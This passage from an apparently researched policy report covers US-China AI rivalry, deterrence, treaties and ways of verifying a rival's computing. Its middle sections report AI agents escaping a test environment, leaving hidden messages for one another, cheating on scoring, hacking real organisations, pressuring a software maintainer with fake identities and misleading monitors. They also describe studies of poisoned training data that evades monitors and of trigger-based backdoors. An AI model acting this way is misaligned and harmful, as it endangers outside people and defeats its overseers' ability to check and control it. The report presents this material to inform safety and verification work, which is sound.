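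Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would be useful even against a determined state. The target would have to divert money from research to protection, and would learn which methods its rivals found most alarming. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least learn how determined it was. So MAIM may slow a race without ending it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly finds that deterrence could give safety research more time, but only temporarily, because better chips and algorithms will eventually make dangerous projects easier.

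Delaney has tried to put numbers on the prediction, with China as the state that threatens and the United States as the leader:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects and set them back by at least six months.
- If that happened too, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

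Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole sequence. By the same figures, there is a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they imply roughly two dangerous confrontations for every three successes. Delaney also thinks verification is crucial to making a successful standoff last, since without it each side would be tempted to break out first.

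Some critics would keep deterrence but change the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to monitor. This would forgo some of the benefits of advanced AI, and it resembles the limits in MIRI's later draft agreement. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, prefer resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making AI systems and what supports them harder to disrupt, which is nearly the opposite of leaving data centres open to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, so that neither country feels it has to start a preventive war.

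### Keeping the lead

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the September talks, argued against a pause on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", he said at an event hosted by Breitbart, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He also sees the US lead as a source of bargaining power, and said in May that it was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

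In April, Bessent put the US lead over China in AI at three to six months, according to Curtis in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. A lead this short is a strong argument against pausing alone, but almost nobody near the frontier proposes that. Anthropic's offer to pause, for instance, applies only if others verifiably stop too.

Bessent's "because", like Vice President Vance's answer about a pause, implies that proof of a Chinese pause would remove the obstacle. The Center for American Progress notices this but allows for a gloomier reading, in which nothing China did would change American policy. Trump's wish to preserve the lead fits the gloomier reading better. A week later, Bessent was open to discussing shared risks with China, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, so in practice he combines competition with dialogue.

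*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) gives a fuller argument for American leadership. McBride and Thierer expect the countries that control AI and its supply chains to gain wealth, military strength and influence. They fear that China, which is exporting networks, data centres and cloud services through its Digital Silk Road, would shape AI at the expense of privacy, transparency and democratic values. They think other countries may resent American dominance, but that the alternative is almost certainly worse. On this view, making AI safe means ensuring that a democracy builds it first.

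That might settle who controls the most powerful AI, but a democracy can lose control of a model too. McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025, and the danger became harder to treat as hypothetical after American models broke out of their developers' systems in July 2026. A lead could help if the leader used it for safety work. But with a lead of only three to six months, American developers could slow down very little before they had to choose between caution and staying ahead.

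A policy of staying ahead also relies on Chinese leaders either acquiescing or believing American assurances about how the United States will use its advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that other states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, and that escalation becomes hard to avoid if neither side offers the other any visibility or restraint. The danger is smaller if the lead never becomes decisive, but so is the benefit of winning the race. Peter Wildeford, who criticises MAIM with Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that the lead will become decisive, because the two countries are only months apart.

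### How a treaty could do harm

Opponents of AI treaties argue that a bad agreement can be worse than none. McBride and Thierer expect authoritarian governments to cheat whenever their security or prosperity is at stake. A treaty would then hold back the countries that obey it while the others caught up or moved ahead. McBride and Thierer also fear that such governments would use the negotiations to weaken international norms, as they say Russia and China have done with rules for the internet.

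Their complaint about vagueness is stronger. People within a single country disagree about what a "safe" or "aligned" model would be, so a treaty that required one could be interpreted in many ways. It might restrict what Americans can say or learn through AI. A limit on computation avoids much of this difficulty because inspectors can measure computation without agreeing on values.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that studies internet policy, expects every large state to have a reason to defect from an AI pause and sees no way for the others to force a country as powerful as China or the United States to comply. It also worries that a successful pause would require governments to monitor and control computing all over the world. Its own attempt to set up a neutral body for tracing cyberattacks led it to conclude that designing an institution is easier than getting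 rival states to commit to it. The group is just as wary of treating AI as a weapon in a contest with China, because governments have often used national security to justify restricting people's freedom. The United States, for example, spent decades trying to keep civilians from using strong encryption.

These are good reasons to reject a treaty that its members can't check when it takes effect. They are weaker reasons to reject a limit that lets each side resume work if the other breaks it, provided each side can detect a violation in time. McBride and Thierer doubt that they could, because inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments are unlikely to grant. But a government that can't tell whether China is keeping to a limit will also find it hard to know how far ahead of China it is. It can estimate its lead from the models that Chinese companies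 release, but those reveal little about a secret project. A state that stays in the race therefore needs some of the same information as one that signs a treaty, and has to get it without its rival's help.

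## Whether AI safety is a problem of trust or of engineering

A state could know everything about how its rival builds AI and still not know whether the result is safe, because the rival may not know either. Verified limits, dialogue, coalitions and deterrence mostly deal with how governments and companies treat one another. But some of the danger comes from how poorly anyone understands AI systems, and that danger would remain even if every government and company were honest.

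### The argument for trust

One argument for treating safety as a matter of trust has three premises:

1. Safety work uses time, staff and chips that a developer could spend on making its models more capable.
2. Developers and states that suspect their rivals of skimping on safety will skimp too, for fear of falling behind.
3. A safety method protects nobody if developers don't use it.
4. Therefore, better methods will do little good until rivals have some confidence in one another.

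Some people inside the industry hold the second premise. Axios quotes Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, who compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. But the premise is too broad. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that a model that does what its developer intends is also a more useful product, so companies have strong reasons to work on alignment anyway. The argument applies only to safety work that costs a developer more than it earns.

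Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but too dangerous for everyone else. No company would sell a model that malfunctioned every day. If engineers cut the failures to one a year, selling it might become profitable, even if that failure could shut down a hospital and other people would bear most of the harm. Better engineering would then have made things worse, unless a regulator stepped in or the company held back because it was confident that its competitors would too.

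Another argument doesn't depend on anyone cutting corners:

1. An aligned system does what its developer, or the state behind the developer, wants.
2. States sometimes want to dominate or harm one another.
3. Therefore, a system aligned to one state's aims may threaten another state, and better alignment may make the threat worse.

Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the system is aligned to. They mainly have malicious actors in mind, but the reasoning also applies between states. If an American model for attacking computer networks always obeyed its operators, Chinese officials would have less reason to fear an accident, but they would have more reason to fear that the operators would order an attack, and alignment research can't remove that fear.

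### The argument for engineering

The opposing argument starts from how little developers can predict:

1. Developers can't yet predict reliably what a model they train will do.
2. A developer with good intentions can therefore build a misaligned system by mistake.
3. To trust a developer is to rely on its good faith and care.
4. Therefore, trust in the developer is not evidence that its system is safe.

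The conclusion is slightly too strong, because a careful developer is more likely to find a fault and admit to it, though a disclosure is only weak evidence of care. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems without permission, and a British government institute found that models it was testing had targeted real people. Neither the developers nor the institute had intended this.

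These arguments are compatible, since developers may fail to use the safety methods they have, and those methods may also be inadequate. In a combined view, engineers produce evidence about a system and institutions make that evidence believable. If a Chinese laboratory showed American officials excellent test results, the officials would want to know who ran the tests, whether the laboratory left out any bad results, and whether it tested the model it actually uses. MIRI suggests running tests inside secure hardware that confirms the tested weights match those in use, which could catch a laboratory that substituted a weaker model. But existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a determined state from cheating.

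Outside scrutiny can improve the evidence even when nobody suspects a developer of lying, as Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material in August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

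An institution can't make evidence more reliable than the tests that produced it. If no test can detect a particular fault in a model, even an honest inspector will report that the fault is absent. Guest and colleagues warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security in this way and lead people to drop other precautions. How much institutions can increase trust therefore depends on what outsiders can learn about a model.

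### The OpenAI incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over part of the company's research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this. It was taking a test of 898 difficult cybersecurity tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many copies of the model were working as separate agents that were not supposed to communicate, but they found a way to leave one another messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. They then searched other companies' systems for answers.

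Most of the agents had already cheated their way to an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, but they carried on because they had misjudged the scoring. Other agents saw the messages, reasoned that the activity was unethical and refused to join in. So the same model could behave well in one run and badly in the next, and a tester who saw only a few runs might have seen only good behaviour.

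OpenAI had early warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise what was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many of its models, but not during these tests. It says that the monitoring system it had by late August, which it had improved with hindsight, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

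If a foreign government had asked OpenAI in June whether its models were under control, company leaders might have said yes in good faith and been wrong. The government couldn't have tested the model itself, because only OpenAI had it. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A state that accepts a foreign model therefore needs test results for the exact set-up it will use. A good result for ChatGPT wouldn't cover the same model without ChatGPT's safeguards.

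OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an independent investigation the same day. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the incident and let the Chinese side ask questions. Such a briefing might have earned more trust than a good test score, since a country has little reason to invent a failure that embarrasses its own leading company.

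### The Mythos 5 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident in its own testing on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models. In 10 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

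AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a customer would see such behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, though Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even with the correct instructions. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Better alignment or diplomacy would not have fixed that failure of routine practice.

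Few outsiders are better placed than AISI to study a frontier model. It had the developers' cooperation and could turn off their filters, but it learned of the attack from general network security rather than from the test, which measured hacking skill. A state that tested a foreign model only for the dangers it expected could easily miss others.

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had done this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the exercise from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They inserted up to 16 clarifications into the model's notes on its earlier work, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of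 25 runs.

When asked directly, with about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. A foreign official who interviewed the model about its principles might have been reassured. Some of its reasoning would also have misled a monitor. It often decided that the maintainer was simulated, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues judged clearly invalid, and its errors always favored carrying on.

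To find out whether other models would do the same, they built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models from Anthropic (Mythos and Opus) and OpenAI (GPT) through them.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave in its reasoning when it held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
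| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it ran into practical difficulties. A more capable model with the same inclinations might overcome them.

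The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. These models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. They may be better behaved, or better at recognizing tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on which explanation is right. GPT-6 Astra's 32% could instead be too high, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might be more careful if it thought the targets were real.

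Even without this problem, a score of zero does not rule out attacks. Opus 5.5 completed 300 runs. By a standard statistical rule, an event that never happens in 300 independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300, at 95% confidence). At that upper limit, a million similar tasks would produce about 10,000 attempted attacks. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of alignment as still at an early stage. Alignment is also harder to test than capability, because one success is enough to show that a model can do something, but no number of runs can show that it never will.

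Access still makes a big difference. AISI's investigators could distinguish GPT-5.5's zero from Opus 5.5's only because they could read the models' full reasoning. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. A government that OpenAI had not given access could not have discovered this itself before the release.

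### Training data that passes inspection

A state that can't learn enough by testing a finished model might ask to inspect its training data. Two studies from late 2026 suggest this would help less than the state might hope.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude wrote training examples intended to misalign a small research model. The examples had to get past an automated monitor like the ones Anthropic uses on its training data, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment deliberately favoured Claude, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. But a government that wanted to hide something from foreign inspectors would have the same advantage if it knew how their monitor worked.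 Inspectors could keep the monitor secret, but then the government would have to let unknown software read its companies' data.

The second study concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when it meets a particular trigger, such as a word or a name. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. A model trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

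Clarke and colleagues think the clean data works by providing a contrast. If every list in the training data comes with the name Michael, the model can't learn whether German goes with the name or with lists of numbers in general. The clean lists rule out the second possibility. When the researchers held the total at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and disappeared when all were clean or all were poisoned.

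A similar experiment replaced the harmless trait of answering in German with a harmful one, and it also worked, though less strongly. Clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present, but did not change the rate when the trigger was absent. The researchers adjusted small existing models instead of training models from scratch, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems.

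If a backdoor depends on the full mixture of training data, an inspector who trained a test model on only a suspicious batch might find nothing wrong. To find the backdoor, the inspector would need the whole mixture, in the proportions the developer used, which a company would be very reluctant to show a foreign government. The developer might not know about the backdoor either. AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, suggested in October 2025 that poisoning a model's data may be easier than people had believed. An outsider could therefore corrupt an honest company's model, and trusting the company would not prevent this.

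### Hidden loyalties

A backdoor is especially worrying if it makes a model serve someone other than its user. Suppose a trade ministry in state A uses a model from state B to analyse negotiating positions. If the model had a hidden backdoor favouring B, it might give excellent advice for years and then slant it during one important negotiation with B. Testers in A could ask it thousands of questions without finding the trigger. In the German experiment, someone who tried every name except Michael would have found a normal model.

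A model can also favour its maker without a trigger, and perhaps without anyone intending it. Qureshi describes research by Owain Evans, who also worked on the German experiment. In this research, users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI, and it didn't disclose the bias. Researchers could find this bias by changing the company's name and comparing the answers. A bias that appeared only in a rare kind of negotiation would be much harder to find.

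Audits catch some disloyal models. Anthropic researchers audited models trained to commit sabotage and found, for example, one that was supposed to repair a safety monitor but instead switched off the monitor's ability to detect misalignment. The researchers say their main limitation is that they focused on open sabotage, and a hostile state would presumably choose a subtler kind.

None of these studies found a loyalty that a government had planted, and a state that did plant one would risk its companies' foreign sales if anyone discovered it. But a government can reduce the danger without settling whether a backdoor exists. AISI (2026) concluded from its own incident that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. State A could likewise keep B's model off sensitive networks, limit what it can change and have a person or a different model check its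 work. These precautions work better against a model that attacks computers than against one that gives slanted advice, because the advice does its damage through the people who read it.

### Whether open weights earn trust

China presents openness as a reason to trust its AI. The Center for American Progress reports that openness was the first theme of Xi's speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Many observers took this as a reference to models that anyone can download. Such models are central to China's AI strategy abroad, whereas the leading American companies keep their best models closed. The US government has so far left Chinese open-weight models out of its voluntary framework for frontier AI, and the think tank points out that they face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do.

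Open weights solve several of the problems above. A state that has the weights can run any test it likes without the developer knowing, and can be sure it is testing the model it will use. It can also run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't read its questions or cut off its access. Keeping access may matter most to countries that saw Washington restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

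The US government has been warier of Chinese models than its rules suggest. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, but American technology companies objected and it had not acted by September. The accusation is about how the developers made their models, and a distilled model could still be safe to use.

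A stronger reason for caution is that a government that downloads an open model gets its weights but not its training data. Nobody can yet tell from the weights alone whose interests a model has been trained to serve. Any backdoor would be included in the download, but the developer's external filters might not be, and whoever runs the model can remove many of its built-in safeguards. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend limits on openly releasing the most powerful models.

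But very little of this is specific to China. Officials in Beijing or Brasília have the same reasons to keep American models out of their power grids, and a closed American model is harder to examine than an open Chinese one. Any country can reasonably bar foreign models from its most sensitive systems, because tests can't rule out a hidden loyalty and a mistake there would do serious damage. It is harder to justify treating a Chinese model as unsafe for ordinary work just because it is Chinese, when the user can test it and control what it can access.

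Open weights therefore give other countries good reason to rely on the supply of Chinese AI, and somewhat weaker reason to rely on how it behaves. They don't help with models that a developer keeps to itself, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. A state would have to look at a rival's computing to learn that the rival was training a similar model.

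## Whether a state can check a rival's computing without seeing its secrets

An inspector standing beside a running computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) uses this example to explain why visiting a rival's data centres isn't enough. To find out more, the inspector needs tools that read the data passing through the machines, but the owner has good reasons to keep those data private. They include the model's weights, the code and training data that would help a rival build its own model, and customers' questions, which may contain business plans or medical records.

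The task is to prove one fact about a computation while hiding everything else. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, calls this "structured transparency". The parties agree in advance on a narrow set of claims that outsiders may check. The system then reveals whether those claims are true, but not the weights, the training and customer data or the contents of safety tests. Ideally, a foreign official would receive only the word "pass".

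### Checking one claim from start to finish

Suppose state B says that the chips in one of its data centres run only a model that both B and state A have approved. A wants to know that B isn't running anything else, though the approval itself may have been a mistake. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya describes how A could find out and asks engineers and security experts to point out flaws in the plan.

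B would start by giving A a confidential list of the data centre's chips. Nuclear facilities already have to give the IAEA similar lists of their nuclear material by type, quantity and location. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an equivalent for data centres but rates its feasibility as low, because no international body has the power to demand one. Two governments could exchange lists directly under a treaty. The lists might help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that this danger didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were.

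Next, A needs a record of what the chips do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap, a device that copies the data travelling along a cable, on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The taps would capture customers' questions coming in and the model's answers going out. B might still run a forbidden program inside the building, but it would struggle to get the results out without leaving a record.

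B keeps this record. For each batch of data, the tap calculates a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and sends only the hash to A. Changing even one character of the data would produce a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because A can detect whether B has altered the record since. B commits to the approved model's weights in the same way.

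Weeks or months later, A picks some of the hashes at random. B has to put the matching data into a sealed facility, where computers recalculate the hashes to check that B hasn't changed the data. They then load the approved model, give it the same questions with the same settings, and compare its answers with those in the record. Engineers call this step recomputation. If data are missing or don't match their hash, B fails the check. If the answers differ, B may have run another model or misreported its settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides would investigate. If everything matches, A learns only that the sample passed.

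Both governments have to trust the sealed facility, and researchers have proposed different places for it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. Cankaya would use a room on B's own site, so that confidential data never leave the site, even encrypted. A and B would each install their own computers in the room and give them the same data, and no result would leave until the outputs of both sides' computers matched. B would probably find this easier to accept, but A would have to rely on guards and cameras on B's territory.

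Recomputation works best if the same question produces exactly the same answer twice. AI chips round numbers as they add them up, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, so a second run often gives a slightly different answer. If auditors accept near matches, B could hide messages in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

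*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, June 2026) suggests that auditors may not have to accept near matches. In its tests, ordinary AI software on several types of Nvidia chip produced results identical to the last bit whenever the type of chip, the software and the settings stayed the same. The only exceptions came from certain routines for compressed models, which modern software rarely uses. One of the settings, the number of requests a chip handles together, changes constantly, but B could log it as one extra number at each step.

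Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts the exact results that four types of Nvidia chip will produce when running a small model. With a tool like this, A could check B's work without owning or trusting the same chips. But the check would be slow. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating AI chips in software costs around 10,000 times as much as using them, so A could check only very small samples.

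None of this would help A find chips that B has hidden elsewhere. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. Chips already in use would be difficult to track, because inspectors would have to establish who owns them and where they are. Krawec suggests a cheap supplement modelled on a database that IAEA analysts use, which collects news reports, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission. But a state that hides a data centre will also try to keep it out of the news, so the database might miss it.

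### How many checks are enough

Re-running everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so A checks a sample. Suppose 0.1% of the recorded work breaks the rule. A single random check then has a 99.9% chance of missing the problem. The chance that n checks all miss it is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of catching at least one breach is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for different numbers of checks, and for a cheat ten times smaller.

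| Random checks | Chance of a catch if 0.1% of the work breaks the rule | Chance of a catch if 0.01% does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | More than 99.9% | 95% |

A sample of 3,000 is almost as informative about a billion records as about a million, so a scheme like this could work even in very large data centres.

In a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, 0.1% of the work is equivalent to the output of 100 chips. At full speed for a year, 100 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit for training a model in the agreement that MIRI's researchers drafted. But if A made 3,000 checks a month throughout that year, the chance of missing the breach every time would be less than one in a trillion. Cankaya argues that this favours the inspector, since a state cheating in secret has to escape detection every time.

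Above all, these figures hold only if the record is complete. The formula gives the chance of finding a breach that is somewhere in the record. If B does its forbidden work on hidden chips, or sends the results out through a cable with no tap, A could make a million checks and find nothing. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the taps capture all the traffic, and they leave the search for undeclared chips to others. A must also choose its sample after B has committed to the record, or B would know which parts to keep clean. The checks must also be able to detect a breach in the work they sample. If they detect only half of the breaches, A needs about twice as many checks.

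Honest errors can also look like cheating. If faulty equipment makes one record in a thousand fail its check, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if A treated every bug as cheating. But if A accepted every excuse, B could pass off a real breach as a malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system until they know its usual faults, and to agree beforehand on the stages of investigating a mismatch. Exact recomputation would help because it removes one of the most common innocent explanations for a mismatch.

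### Which agreements states could verify, and when

Harack, Trager and more than 20 colleagues, many of them at Oxford, asked how much verification would be possible under unfavourable conditions. They made four pessimistic assumptions:

1. Developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors will have to cover small sites as well as large ones.
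2. Better algorithms may quickly increase what a developer can do with a given amount of computing.
3. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
4. Treaties may have to cover that secret work in detail.

They then rated five families of agreement, dividing rules on AI into those for data centres and those for weapons.

| Family of agreement | Example | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
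| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what is known about AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources | Working towards a common international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an emergency inside computer systems | No | Maybe |
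| Regulate data centres | Rules on developing and running AI | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Rules on weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would require major investment. Checks on data centres could be possible within a few years, but technical and political barriers may prevent detailed rules for mobile devices, especially weapons. Harack and colleagues also conclude that governments can improve their future options now by funding research and by keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment.

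The agreements that states can already verify mostly involve sharing things. An agreement to slow down AI development would fall under the rules for data centres, which states can't yet verify. Harack and colleagues forecast that states could do so within a few years if governments made a serious effort, but they say little will happen without political will. Their forecast dates from 2025, so some of that time has already passed.

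The Oxford study considers producing the commitments that A needs with either network taps or confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips that runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement of which program it ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says confidential computing already works on a limited scale for data that aren't very sensitive. *Beyond Training* (2026) classes it as "near-term" for proving which model produced an answer, because several cloud companies have the hardware and could adapt it if a regulator gave them two or three years. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it is better suited to checking a single chip than a whole frontier training run. B could therefore use it to support a claim about an approved model sooner than a claim about training.

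AI companies have their own reasons to develop such proofs. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the proofs could help a developer detect whether an insider has tampered with its model, and show an auditor that the model in use is the one outsiders tested. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. Mathematicians are working on versions that need no special chip. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks a few random parts of a calculation so that a customer can detect whether the server used a substantially different model. The method doesn't cover training, and a small change to the model could go undetected. These commercial tools are a useful start, but a government checking on a great power faces a much stronger opponent than a company guarding against a dishonest employee.

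### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, break the problem into four questions. Did B's chips do the work B declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the same chips do anything else? Does B have other chips? A scheme is about as strong as its weakest answer, because a cheat will exploit whichever question the inspectors are worst at answering.

They propose six layers of verification. These overlap with the three approaches that Shih and colleagues discuss, but each layer is meant to be enough on its own to answer all four questions if states implement it fully.

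| Layer | How it works | How ready it is | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside AI chips | The chips sign records of their own work | Some versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them | Repairing a flaw may mean replacing the chip |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the owner declared | Needs more research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips | Difficult to build, install and secure |
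| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and other signals, while trusted computers re-run some of the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain unsolved | Imprecise, so small violations could slip through |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence, possibly for a reward | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
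| Interviews with staff | Inspectors ask narrow, agreed questions and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The methods states could use at short notice depend mainly on people. Large AI projects have been hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. The published credits name 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But Baker and colleagues warn that this safeguard against secrecy will weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026. A secret project to automate AI research might need few human researchers and so have few potential whistleblowers.

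The technical layers would be more precise, but they aren't yet secure. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of the security features the chip layer relies on. Nvidia shipped nearly four million data centre chips in 2023 by one estimate, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices look more practical because engineers can add them to existing data centres and design them purely for security. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy such devices with as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to spread.

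### Letting inspectors in before the technology is ready

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argue that states could start verifying agreements sooner if they gave each other more physical access. The vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research at the time, but some of those methods serve only to let a state avoid admitting inspectors.

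A state could check roughly where a rival's chips are by having each chip answer signals from servers around the world, because the delay shows how far away the chip is. Engineers would have to stop the owner from extracting the chip's secret key and using it to fake the answers. Alternatively, inspectors could visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras. MIRI says states could do this almost immediately and compares it to inspections under the START nuclear treaties.

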